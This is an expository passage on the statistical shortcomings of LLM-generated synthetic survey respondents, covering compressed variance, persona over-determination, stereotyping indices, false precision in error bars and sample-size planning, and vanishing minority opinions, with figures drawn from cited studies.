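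Gemini's answers on satisfaction with life show that a near-human total spread can hide a large loss of variation. Its mean on this question was within a tenth of a standard deviation of the human mean, and its SD ratio was 0.95, so checking both would have revealed almost nothing wrong. But the persona explained 92% of the variance in Gemini's answers, compared with 22% in people's. The unexplained variance was 0.072 for Gemini and 0.776 for people, so about nine tenths of the disagreement among people with similar profiles was missing.

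The averages also combine questions with very different results. On whether children should learn obedience, both models produced about one and a half times the human variance, and the variance explained by the persona alone exceeded the total variance of people's answers. Gemini's total variance was higher than people's on six of the 15 questions, and GPT-5-mini's on two. On interest in politics, both models varied much less than people, with total variances of 0.23 for Gemini and 0.13 for GPT-5-mini. The answer "quite interested" made up 80% of Gemini's replies and 89% of GPT-5-mini's, but 33% of people's. This was the only question on which both models had too little variation between personas as well as within them. GPT-5-mini also had slightly too little variation between personas on whether the political system gives people a say.

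### Is the missing part only noise?

Some of the unexplained variation among people is measurement error. Respondents mishear a question, pick a number carelessly or are in a bad mood, and it may seem an advantage that a model leaves this out. Suchecki and Florès tested how much of the gap such noise could explain. If 30% of the variance in people's answers were noise, the persona would explain about 27% of the remaining variance instead of 19%. The persona explains 88% of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers, after removing the model's own variation between repeated calls. For a typical question, more than three quarters of the variance in human answers would have to be noise to close the gap.

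On the same assumption, noise would account for 0.30 of the 0.808 variance that the persona leaves unexplained in people. The remaining 0.51 or so would be lasting differences among people with similar profiles, which is still twice Gemini's total unexplained variance and more than three times GPT-5-mini's. Synthetic answers meant to replace those from a real survey also need the noise, because the survey's error bars include it.

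The regression could also be too simple, since it adds up the effects of the attributes and ignores combinations, such as schooling mattering more in one country than another. A more flexible method that allowed for combinations raised the explained share only from 19% to 21% for people, and to 74% and 77% for the two models.

If GPT-5-mini's repeated answers could stand in for different people with the same description, their variance would be close to the human unexplained variance of 0.808. In Suchecki and Florès's repeat test, it averaged 0.098 across all 15 questions, or 12% of the human figure. The share ranged from 4.5% for satisfaction with life to 31.5% for the view that the country needs loyalty to its leaders.

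That 0.098 is also about two thirds of the 0.147 that the persona left unexplained in GPT-5-mini's answers. Most of what looked like individuality in this model was therefore random variation between calls. A person who is more worried than their profile suggests will usually still be more worried next week, but a synthetic respondent's deviation from its profile mostly disappears when the question is repeated.

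Gemini's figure of 0.255 probably overstates its within-persona variance even more. Suchecki and Florès ran Gemini at temperature zero, so it should nearly always give the same answer for two people with identical descriptions, and its true within-persona variance should be close to zero. The 0.255 most likely arises because Gemini's answers depend on the persona in ways too irregular for the regression to predict.

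### Why the persona explains too much

In imputation terms, a synthetic answer resembles a best guess for the profile more than a random draw from the people who fit it. But with ordinary best guesses, the variance between personas would be only what the profile really explains, here 0.192, and both models produced far more than that. Their answers depended too strongly on some attributes and varied with others that hardly affect people's answers.

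Suchecki and Florès divided the explained variation among the attributes by adding them to the regression in many different orders and averaging each one's contribution. Country accounted for 32% of the explained variation in people's answers, 14% in Gemini's and 9% in GPT-5-mini's. The 21 personal values accounted for 37% in people's answers, 53% in Gemini's and 70% in GPT-5-mini's. In absolute terms, the values produced more than four times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's.

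The models' answers depended most on a value close in meaning to the question. On whether the government should reduce income differences, the rating for equal treatment accounted for 14% of the explained variation in people's answers, 48% in Gemini's and 67% in GPT-5-mini's. Country mattered most for people on this question. On personal responsibility for climate change, the rating for caring about nature accounted for 25% of the explained variation in people's answers, 54% in Gemini's and 62% in GPT-5-mini's. The prompt's layout may have contributed, because the values always came just before the question, and the study didn't test another order.

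Some of the extra variation exaggerates a real pattern, and some matches no pattern in the human answers. The regression on human answers gives an expected answer for every persona. Gemini's answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with these expected answers, and GPT-5-mini's had 0.55. The published correlations and variances for the 15 questions imply that about 0.32 of Gemini's 0.617 follows the human pattern. The other 0.30 comes from differences between personas that don't match average differences between such people. For GPT-5-mini, about 0.20 of the 0.468 follows the human pattern, which is almost exactly the human amount, and the other 0.27 is spurious.

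This helps explain why persona-driven answers poorly predicted what the individuals behind the personas said. Their correlation with the matched person's actual answer averaged 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Predictions from the ordinary regression, which was trained on human answers, reached 0.44.

Suchecki and Florès also tested what happens when the persona contains less information. Removing a line from a persona should not change the total spread of a faithful sample, because people don't become more alike when a researcher knows less about them. The variation that the missing attribute used to explain should reappear as disagreement among people who now share a description. For each question, the researchers deleted the three attributes that had mattered most to GPT-5-mini and asked again about 1,000 personas:

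| | Explained by the persona | Unexplained | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 attributes | 0.427 | 0.186 | 0.613 |
| Three strongest deleted | 0.230 | 0.198 | 0.428 |

The explained part fell by 0.197 but the unexplained part rose by only 0.012, so nearly all the variation that the deleted lines had produced disappeared. The most common answer's average share rose from 45% to 55%. Keeping the three lines in the prompt but replacing their values with "not recorded" had almost the same effect, so the shorter prompt was not the main cause.

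This result may be part of the reason the Singapore sample lost so much more spread than the European ones. Its personas contained no personal values, so the model had fewer cues for varying its answers. But the questions and models also differed, and no study has yet compared the two sets of personas on the same questions.

A longer persona can increase the total spread in this way without restoring disagreement among similar people. Suchecki and Florès cite a separate analysis by Florès of digital twins from the dataset that Peng and colleagues used. Even with up to 500 of a person's own answers in the prompt, a few profile variables predicted the twins' answers better than they predicted the real people's answers.

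### Fewer independent opinions

The comparisons so far cover one question at a time, but people also differ in how they combine opinions. For example, someone may be religious, worried about the climate and opposed to income redistribution. A synthetic sample can have the right variance on each question and still contain too few such combinations.

Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns a set of answers contains. They calculated it from the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between the questions, numbers that show how much variation lies along each independent pattern. Writing the eigenvalues as λ, the ratio is

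(sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

For two questions with correlation r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r, and the ratio is 2/(1 + r²). It is 2 when the answers are unrelated, 1.6 when r is 0.5, and 1 when one answer fully determines the other. With 15 questions, the maximum is 15.

People scored 9.67, Gemini 5.03 and GPT-5-mini 5.31, so the human answers contained nearly ten independent patterns and the synthetic ones about five. Solving the same formula for the typical size of the correlation between two questions (the root mean square, which ignores the sign) gives about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. Some of a synthetic respondent's answers therefore predict the others much better than a person's would.

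These correlations are surprisingly strong, since separate calls would weaken the links between answers in an otherwise faithful sample. Here, however, the persona explains around 70% of the variance instead of 19%. If the same few values drive the answers to many questions, those answers rise and fall together, which can make the correlations too strong.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found the same pattern in a larger set of 28 models. They compared the models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, on 52 attitude questions. The personas' attitudes were much more tightly linked than people's. Holding traits constant also weakened the links far more in the models than in people, as expected if the persona's traits are what link its answers.

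The Singapore results are more mixed. Lam and colleagues found that links between answers to the ethical questions were slightly too strong, while those between answers to the immigration questions were clearly too weak. Severe compression can weaken such links, because when nearly everyone gives the same answer to a question, there is little variation left to relate to other answers.

### Flattened groups and caricatures

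*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) offers a measure that helps reconcile two seemingly contradictory criticisms of synthetic samples. One is that models flatten social groups, so that everyone sounds alike. The other is that models caricature groups, so that a conservative always gives the conservative answer.

They start from η² (eta-squared), the share of the variance in answers that lies between groups:

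η² = between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance)

η² is 0 if the groups have the same average answer and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same answer while the groups differ. The stereotyping index is η² for the model minus η² for people. A positive index means that a characteristic such as political leaning predicts the synthetic answers better than it predicts the human ones. This is the same fault as over-determination, measured for one characteristic at a time.

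Chen and colleagues tested two Claude models from Anthropic and two Llama models from Meta on ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. In their most extreme example, confidence in banks, political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variance in real Americans' answers and up to 67% in the synthetic answers. Among real Americans, the share with "a great deal" of confidence varies only between 13% and 24% across seven categories from liberal to conservative. On whether men should work while women look after the home, political leaning explained about 10% of the variance in people's answers and 60 to 69% in the models' answers.

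A model can get a positive index by reducing the variance within groups or by exaggerating the differences between them. Suppose, as in the earlier score example, that the human variance is 20 between groups and 80 within them, so η² is 0.2. A model that keeps the group averages but cuts the variance within groups to 20 raises η² to 0.5. Another model keeps the full 80 within groups but pushes the averages apart until the variance between groups is also 80, which also gives an η² of 0.5. Both models have an index of +0.3, but the first has a total variance of 40, less than half the human total of 100, while the second has 160.

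Telling these cases apart requires comparing the group averages. Chen and colleagues calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale, then measured the gap between the highest and lowest groups. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the median gap was 2.3 times the human gap on the US questions and 2.5 times on the international ones. The averages had moved apart, so shrinking variance within groups can't be the whole explanation. In the most striking case, a question about how far the government should provide for everyone, education groups differed by less than five percentage points among real people and by 74 points among synthetic respondents.

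Both complaints can therefore be true of the same sample. Chen and colleagues use "flatten" to mean losing differences between groups, and their results contradict the claim that models do this to opinions linked to identity. But a model can also flatten a group by removing disagreement among its members, as the small unexplained variances in Suchecki and Florès's data show. The effect on minority views within a group is a further problem.

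The typical exaggeration is smaller than the bank example suggests. Excluding one Llama test in which most outputs were unusable, the median index for each model and prompt type was between 0.03 and 0.14. Some of that may come from the design, because Chen and colleagues compared about 100 synthetic respondents per question with thousands of real ones, and groups in a small sample differ by chance. With seven political categories and 100 respondents, chance alone produces an η² of about 6/99, or 0.06. Small samples also inflate the gap between the highest and lowest group. But chance can't produce a figure like 67%, and Suchecki and Florès found over-determination with 14,000 respondents and a method that guards against this error.

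More capable models did not do better either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher, and so worse, median index than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on both surveys, and the larger Llama model had a higher one than the smaller when both gave single answers.

### How one score can hide the loss

Validation reports often summarise the match between a synthetic and a human sample in one number, commonly by comparing the overall share of people who pick each option. This kind of score can miss compression because it ignores who picked what. Suppose a human sample has two equally large groups, and half the people in each support a policy. In the synthetic sample, everyone in the first group supports it and nobody in the second does. Overall support is 50% in both samples, so the score is perfect even though the synthetic sample has lost all disagreement within the groups.

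Chen and colleagues found something close to this in their tests. They measured the overall match with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the probability of each answer instead of a single choice, the divergence on the US questions was only 0.017, an excellent match by the usual standard. But the model also exaggerated group differences more than any other on those questions, with a median stereotyping index of 0.104 in the same test.

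A score that combines several checks can also hide the problem, because good results on some checks offset a bad result on another. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models employee profiles from a Lithuanian survey of 263 people, which had 68 questions about change at work, engagement and performance. Their composite score covers six properties, including the distribution of answers, the correlations between them and the differences between demographic groups. The best model scored 0.81, which seems close to the 0.89 scored by the real answers of the 100 people whose profiles the models received.

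In the same study, a simple statistical model that used no language model scored 0.82 after the researchers fitted it to other employees' answers. The synthetic respondents also used a narrower part of the answer scale. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers across the questionnaire was 0.79 points for synthetic respondents and 1.19 for people. (This differs from within-persona variance because it compares one respondent's answers to different questions.) Given one human and one synthetic questionnaire, a basic classifier typically identified which was which 99% of the time.

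The difference also affected what an analyst could learn from the data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a regression on synthetic questionnaires and used it to predict real employees' answers. Its average R², the share of variance it predicted, was −0.14, so its predictions were worse than giving every employee the average answer. The human benchmark was 0.28.

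## False precision in error bars and sample sizes

The usual error bar gets shorter when answers vary less and when there are more of them. In a synthetic sample, compressed variance and extra answers generated at almost no cost can both shorten the error bar without adding information about the population.

### The error of a synthetic mean

Suppose a researcher estimates a population mean by averaging k independent synthetic answers. The answers have standard deviation s, and their long-run mean differs from the population's by a bias b. The average squared error of the estimate is

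b² + s²/k

The usual error bar measures only the second term, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. The first term doesn't depend on k.

In the earlier five-point climate example, the true mean is 3.0 and the human standard deviation is 1.1. If the model's mean is 3.1 and its standard deviation is 0.45, the bias in the mean is less than a tenth of a human standard deviation, small enough to pass most validation checks.

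| Answers drawn (k) | Margin of the 95% interval | Typical actual error | Coverage | Coverage if synthetic answers varied as much as people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.18 | 0.13 | 80% | 93% |
| 100 | ±0.09 | 0.11 | 40% | 85% |
| 400 | ±0.04 | 0.10 | under 1% | 56% |
| 1,000 | ±0.03 | 0.10 | 0% | 18% |
| 10,000 | ±0.01 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |

An interval centred on 3.1 excludes the true mean of 3.0 once k reaches 78. With the human spread, that would happen at 465. Compression makes the interval miss the true mean with about a sixth as many answers, but restoring the spread only postpones the miss. Because the bias of 0.1 equals the standard error of a random sample of 121 people, even unlimited synthetic answers estimate this mean only about as well as 121 interviews.

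With a larger bias, the interval misses the truth after only a few simulated answers. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, plot a simulated yes/no question on which 40% of people say yes but the model's long-run share is 60%. In their run, the interval excludes the true 40% from about 18 answers onwards. They propose choosing k, the number of simulated answers, by checking intervals against questions that people have already answered.

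The same pattern appears in real polling data. When Morris and colleagues increased their synthetic sample from 500 to 5,000, the average error on national results fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points, while the conventional margin of error for a result near 50% would have fallen from 4.4 points to 1.4. Errors within political parties stayed around 11 points.

The error bar measures how much the model's own mean would vary between runs, but only for one prompt and one version of the model. The political scientists who tested ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo in 2023 repeated a prompt in July that they had first used in April. OpenAI had updated the model in between, and the coldest ratings of social groups had become warmer and the warmest somewhat cooler, a change that the April error bars did not account for.

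A large nominal sample can also distort polling averages. An average that weights polls by sample size would give 50,000 synthetic respondents as much weight as 50 polls of 1,000 people each. The US polling-average site 50+1 (2026) excludes synthetic polls, partly because its models cannot determine how much information such a sample contains. AAPOR's *Code of Ethics* (2026) does not count generated responses as research participants, and AAPOR's guidance on AI requires disclosure of the number of human respondents, which is zero for a fully synthetic sample.

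### Planning a study with synthetic data

Researchers sometimes run a synthetic pilot to decide how many people to recruit. The ChatGPT test included a calculation of how this would affect a study of hostility between US parties. In 2012, people who identified with a party rated it an average of 47.4 points above the other party on the 0-to-100 thermometer. The imagined study would test whether that gap has since widened. The gap was 7.8 points wider in the human data from 2016 and 2020, with a standard deviation of 31.4, and 12.5 points wider in the synthetic data, with a standard deviation of 16.1.

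Power is the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists. For 99% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed is roughly 18.4 × (standard deviation/effect)². The synthetic figures give 30.5, and a small correction for having to estimate the standard deviation brings this to the published answer of 33. The human figures give about 300. Mixing the two sets of figures separates the two errors:

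| Effect assumed | Standard deviation assumed | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8 (human) | 31.4 (human) | about 300 |
| 7.8 (human) | 16.1 (synthetic) | about 80 |
| 12.5 (synthetic) | 31.4 (human) | about 118 |
| 12.5 (synthetic) | 16.1 (synthetic) | 33 |

The smaller spread cuts the required sample size by a factor of (31.4/16.1)², or 3.8, and the larger effect cuts it by a factor of (12.5/7.8)², or 2.6, for a combined factor of 9.8. The actual ratio is closer to 9 because the correction adds about two people to each total, which is a larger share of the smaller one.

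The inflated effect came from a mean that looked accurate. The model's party gap was 4.7 points wider than people's, which is 15% of a human standard deviation but 60% of the 7.8-point change the study is meant to detect. Validation reports usually compare a model's errors with the spread of human answers, but that comparison is weak evidence of whether the model can measure a small effect.

A researcher who recruited 33 people would have slightly less than a 30% chance of detecting the real increase of 7.8 points. With so few people, an estimated increase would have to exceed about 11 points to be significant, so any significant finding would overstate the real increase by roughly 40% or more.

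Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn that synthetic pilots also exaggerate the correlations between questions, so the human studies that follow are too small. Detecting a correlation of 0.36, the typical size among GPT-5-mini's answers in the European data, takes about 58 respondents at 80% power. Detecting a correlation of 0.20, the typical size among human answers, takes about 194.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends counting independent units, such as distinct prompts or model runs, instead of raw answers. Similarly, the ChatGPT test generated 30 synthetic respondents per real participant but used only the first to calculate uncertainty. Both approaches stop repeated draws from inflating the sample size, but neither reduces the bias.

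*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) puts bias into the formula. In simplified form, if a human study needs N people per condition, a synthetic one needs

N × λ / (1 − |b|/Δ)²

where λ is the synthetic variance divided by the human variance, Δ is the effect of interest and b is the bias. A bias half as large as the effect quadruples the requirement. When the bias equals the effect, no number of answers is enough, and the protocol tells the researcher to stop. The formula is useful for ruling models out, but it addresses only the risk of missing a real effect. A biased model can also find an effect that isn't there, and more answers make that more likely.

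### Effects that exist only in the model

In experiments that compare the answers of people shown different versions of a text, researchers often report the standardised effect, or Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation. Compression inflates d even when the model reproduces the difference in means exactly. A model-to-human SD ratio of 0.51 roughly doubles d, and a ratio of 0.24, the average in the Singapore data, roughly quadruples it.

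Simulated effect sizes can be implausibly large. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) simulated 14 experiments that the Many Labs 2 project had repeated with people, drawing 1,000 answers per set-up from each of four models. At the two lowest temperature settings, 12 standardised effects exceeded 4.0, and the largest was 21.6. No effect in the human data, including the original studies, was above 2.0.

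A significance test depends on the same ratio and on the number of answers. Suppose a change of wording has no effect on people but shifts a model's mean answer by 0.1 on the five-point scale, and the model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.45. With 1,000 answers per condition, almost every run would show a significant effect.

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024), which repeated 156 published psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Depending on the model, 73 to 81% of the main effects replicated. When the original study found no significant effect, the models produced a significant one 68 to 83% of the time. Their effects were about two to three times as large as the human ones, on a scale based on correlations.

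Cui and colleagues suggest that some of the extra findings could reflect cleaner data. Human studies are noisy and often small, so a null result may mean the study missed a real effect. In Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, co-author Ning Li explains that a model called many times remains essentially the same respondent, which produces larger differences between conditions and smaller differences within them. However, low noise doesn't show that the size of a difference is accurate, and a difference caused by the model's bias becomes significant as easily as a real one.

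When people had shown no effect, the synthetic data produced a significant result about as often as it replicated the effect when people had shown one. The comparison is rough, since a replication also had to go in the right direction. Still, a significant synthetic result is by itself very weak evidence that the effect exists in people.

Saynova and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. In nine of their 15 combinations of model and temperature, every study that came out significant had also replicated with people. But at most five of the 14 studies had failed to replicate with people. When a model gave the same answer every time, Saynova and colleagues could not calculate an effect size and counted the study as a failed replication. That rule made the models look good at spotting false findings, but it also made them miss many true ones, half or more in most settings. Extreme compression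 can therefore hide an effect as well as exaggerate one.

### Regression coefficients

Regressions estimate how answers vary with traits such as age or party. The standard error of a coefficient is proportional to the square root of the variance the regression leaves unexplained. In Suchecki and Florès's data, GPT-5-mini's unexplained variance was less than a fifth of the human figure, so the synthetic standard errors would be about 43% of the human ones. A coefficient one standard error from zero in the human data is not statistically significant. Even if the model reproduced that coefficient exactly, it would be 2.3 standard errors from zero in the synthetic data and count as significant.

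The coefficients are often wrong too. The ChatGPT test ran 22 regressions, one for each of 11 social and political groups in each of two survey years, to predict thermometer ratings from the traits in the personas. Of the coefficients from synthetic data, 48% differed significantly from their human counterparts, and 32% of those, or about 15% of all coefficients, had the opposite sign.

The 48% partly reflects the size of the sample, since with thousands of respondents even unimportant differences are statistically significant. The reversals are harder to dismiss, because an analyst would report that a trait is associated with warmer feelings when it is associated with colder ones. The coefficients for ideology matched best, those for party were too strong, and those for the other traits matched far less well. The test also favoured the model, because it used a famous American survey from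 years that the model's training text covered.

High accuracy on individual answers doesn't prevent biased estimates, because accuracy doesn't measure whether the errors are correlated with a variable in the analysis. Suppose a model predicts charitable donations and gets the overall average right, but overestimates Republicans' donations by $2 and underestimates Democrats' by $2. The estimated difference between the parties is then wrong by $4, however many answers the researcher draws. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. A regression on its labels was still biased by roughly 30%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

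### Uses that need less precision

For some questions, researchers need only a ranking or the direction of a difference. If a model rates every product half a point too high, the ranking is unaffected. Compression doesn't matter either, as long as it pulls the means together without making them cross. In the ChatGPT test, the model largely preserved the order in which people rated the social groups, which fits the Colgate-Palmolive result on product concepts.

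Rankings fail when the bias varies between items by more than their true values differ. Morris and colleagues found errors that varied widely between questions, so the top and bottom of a long list are more reliable than the order of two neighbours. Synthetic error bars can't be used to identify the doubtful pairs, because with enough answers every pair looks clearly separated. Ranking populations can be harder than ranking products. Suchecki and Florès cite a study of the same European survey in which the median correlation between synthetic and real country means was −0.03 when the persona didn't name the country and 0.52 when it did.

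Language models often reproduce the direction of an experimental effect. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine experiments in operations management, such as how a product's profit margin affects the quantity people order. One of the two best models, with 72 billion parameters, reproduced seven of the nine results, while a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family failed on six. Across large collections of experiments, Hullman and colleagues report correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.85 between human and synthetic effect sizes, though the synthetic effects were too large on average. A researcher with 20 candidate messages and money to test three can reasonably use a model to choose the three. This is riskier on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, where Hullman and colleagues cite a fall in replication from 77% to 42%.

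For the human test that follows, the standard deviation should come from an earlier survey of people, which is usually easy to find. The effect size should be the smallest that would matter in practice. In the party example, taking only the standard deviation from human data would still have led the researcher to recruit 118 people for a study that needed 300.

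## Minority opinions that disappear

Compression can also remove opinions from a sample, starting with the least common. Suppose 60% of a group give one answer, 32% a second and 8% a third. A model that squares these shares and rescales them to add up to 100% would give the three answers 77%, 22% and 1.4% of the time. Raising the shares to the fourth power instead would give 92%, 7.5% and 0.03%. The second answer would then lose about three quarters of its original share, and the third more than 99%.

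### Why more draws don't help

In 200 interviews with randomly chosen people, an opinion that 8% of the population hold will turn up 16 times on average. If a model gives that opinion a probability of 0.1%, it will turn up 0.2 times on average in 200 synthetic answers. The chance that it never appears in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is its probability:

| Probability of the answer | Expected number in 200 draws | Chance of missing it altogether | Draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
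|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 16 | about 1 in 17 million | 36 |
| 1% | 2 | 13% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 82% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 98% | about 30,000 |

A researcher who draws 3,000 responses will probably see the missing opinion, but will estimate its share at about 0.1% instead of 8%. *HypoSpace* (2025), a test of how many valid explanations a model can generate for the same observations, makes the general point that when a generator's probabilities are sharply peaked, covering the rare items can take an extremely large number of draws, and items with zero probability never appear.

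If none of 200 randomly chosen people holds an opinion, a pollster can be fairly confident that less than 1.5% of the population does. A pollster who gets the same result from 200 synthetic respondents learns something about the model's probabilities but very little about the population.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured how heavily a model's answers concentrate on one option. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 20 opinion questions from Pew surveys, using five personas per question, and repeated each of the 100 combinations of question and persona 50 times. In 57% of the combinations, all 50 answers were the same. In 80%, one answer made up more than 90% of the replies.

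An option with a 5% probability would be absent from 50 draws about 8% of the time, so fifty identical answers don't prove that the other options are nearly impossible. But a second test suggests the concentration can be extreme. When Jang and colleagues told the model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. Across the targets they set, the model's first choice was from about 40 to more than a million times as probable as its second.

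A minority opinion can still have the right overall share if it is the most probable answer for enough of the personas, so researchers have to check for missing minority opinions within groups.

### Groups with almost no dissent

Li, Li and Qiu (2025) made this check in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, using two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies. One asked when the law should permit abortion, with answers from "never" to "always" and an "other" option. The other asked what the government should do about unauthorised immigrants, with four answers from deporting them as felons to letting them qualify for citizenship without penalties. The researchers created one persona for each of the 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion found among the survey's 6,475 participants.

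The researchers tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They recorded the probability each model gave to every option rather than sampling answers, so chance couldn't affect the results. They then computed the variation ratio for each group, which is 1 minus the share of the most common answer. A ratio below 0.05 means that more than 95% of the group give the same answer.

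On abortion, 40% of the human groups had a ratio below 0.05, compared with 80% for both GPT-4 and the largest Llama model, 40% for the middle one and 30% for the smallest. On immigration, the figure was 30% for the human groups and close to 100% for GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models. These three models left out much of the disagreement in the survey, where about 55% of participants favoured citizenship for immigrants who meet certain requirements and each of the other three answers had between 12% and 17%.

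The human figures overstate agreement because 6,475 people in 395 groups is an average of only 16 per group. A group of one has no dissent by definition, and in any group of 20 or fewer, a single dissenter keeps the ratio at 0.05 or above. A rough correction is possible because Li and colleagues calculated how often guessing each group's most common answer would be right, which equals that answer's average share. On abortion this was 77% when every group counted equally, but 56% when larger groups counted for more, so the average human variation ratio is 0.23 by the first method and 0.44 by the second. The models' probabilities don't have this small-sample problem, so the real difference between models and people is probably larger than in the headline comparison. For the same reason, the middle Llama model's match with the human figure on abortion is weak evidence that it preserved dissent.

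The same calculations show how much leaving out minority opinions can raise accuracy on real data. On immigration, with groups weighted by size, answers drawn at the true human rates would match people's answers 45% of the time. All four models reached 55%, and always giving the most common answer would reach 59%. Li and colleagues suspect that training models to produce probable text pushes them towards the most common answer. Their results fit that explanation, but they didn't vary the training, so they can't confirm it.

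Not every question produces near-total agreement. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) prompted a model with group personas on 193 questions. Depending on the group, all the replies within it were the same on between 6 and 17 questions. This is a stricter criterion than near-total agreement, because a single different reply excludes a question from the count.

### Options that nobody chooses

Some of the clearest losses occur in questions that let people tick several answers. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, compared 2,000 US adults with synthetic respondents that GPT-5.2 generated from the same people's demographic and political traits. Of the 77 options in these questions, 27 were chosen by more than 5% of people but fewer than 1% of synthetic respondents, and 24 were chosen by no synthetic respondents. Four of the options that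 the model never chose were each chosen by more than 30% of people. In the most extreme case, 40% of people chose an option that none of the 1,000 synthetic respondents did.

Verasight, which published the study, sells surveys of people, but Doudkin (2026), who has a commercial interest in synthetic panels, found much the same in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*. Doudkin put questions from US and German surveys to as many as five models, with panels of up to 500 personas. No persona chose 66 of the 128 answer options, counting each option once for every model tested. About 22% of real Americans reported having visited an emergency room, but no persona did in the panels of two of the five models. In two of the three German panels, no persona named immigration as an important issue, although 23% of real Germans did.

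Some of these gaps could be due to chance. Doudkin's personas contained only four demographic facts, so the 500 respondents had only 57 to 120 distinct descriptions among them, and repeated answers to the same description hardly varied. A panel like this may be equivalent to only 57 independent draws. Even then, an answer that 22% of people give would be missing from about one in 1.5 million panels. Having had a child, which 2.5% of people reported, would be missing from 5% to 24% of panels. When Doudkin applied a similar check to all six sets of questions in the study, 18 of the 85 empty options had at least a 5% chance of being empty by luck.

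Morris and Leff's results for single-answer questions seem to show the opposite. Across 305 options, the model tended to overestimate rare answers and underestimate common ones. They interpret this as the model drifting towards even splits when it is uncertain. But errors in any direction would produce some of this pattern, because an estimate for an answer with a true share near zero can hardly be too low. The model can also concentrate its answers on an unpopular option. Asked how often they unplug from all digital devices, 11% of people and 53% of synthetic respondents chose "a few times per month", while "daily" fell from 25% to zero and "never" from 16% to zero.

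### A missing minority or a wrong majority

In Verasight's tables for the same survey, 43% of people said an undergraduate degree was "somewhat important" in today's job market, the most common answer. All of the synthetic respondents gave that answer. The model got the most common answer right but produced none of the answers given by the other 57% of people.

When asked how often it had been easy to get the healthcare they needed, 43% of people answered "always", the most common answer, and 15% answered "sometimes". No synthetic respondents answered "always", and 60% answered "sometimes". Among people with incomes below $50,000, "always" was again the most common answer, at 40%, and 17% answered "sometimes". Every synthetic respondent in that income group answered "sometimes".

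The variation ratio detects only the first failure. For the degree question, it falls from 0.57 among people to 0 in the synthetic sample. For the healthcare question, it falls from 0.57 to 0.40, a seemingly moderate loss of variety that doesn't show that the leading answer has changed. The stereotyping index can't separate the two failures either, since it rises when a group becomes more uniform around any answer. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare the leading answer in each group first and then its share. The distinction matters because a wrong majority can change who wins a vote, and adding variation around the leading answer wouldn't correct it, though it could bring back a lost minority.

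More detailed personas can cause the second failure. In Li and colleagues' study, half of the human participants said a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion, which was the most common view. GPT-4 and the largest Llama model also favoured this answer when personas included no more than sex, race and education. When the researchers added religion and weighted the groups by their real sizes, the leading answer changed to a view held by only 23% of participants, that abortion should be permitted only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life.

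In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) found similar forms of both failures in written answers. They compared answers from 3,200 recruited participants with those of four models from 2023, using 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Each model gave 100 answers per question for each identity.

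The researchers use "flattening" to mean the loss of variety within a group. The models' answers were less varied than people's on nearly every measure. After the researchers converted the written answers to a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five points. People rated their own answers and GPT-3.5 rated the models', which may have affected this comparison, but measures applied directly to the text gave the same result. For example, when asked what life is like for non-binary people, the models often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, as if everyone in the group used "they". Human participants pointed out that some also use "he".

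Wang and colleagues use "misportrayal" to mean that a model's answers resemble what outsiders imagine a group would say more than what its members do say. To measure this, they asked people to answer as members of groups they didn't belong to. They made 24 comparisons per identity, using four models and six measures of similarity. When the question was what life is like in American society, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it dwelt on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. The effect did not appear in narrower tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive. Wang and colleagues suggest that it arises because training text rarely records who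 wrote it, so explicit mentions of a group often come from outsiders.

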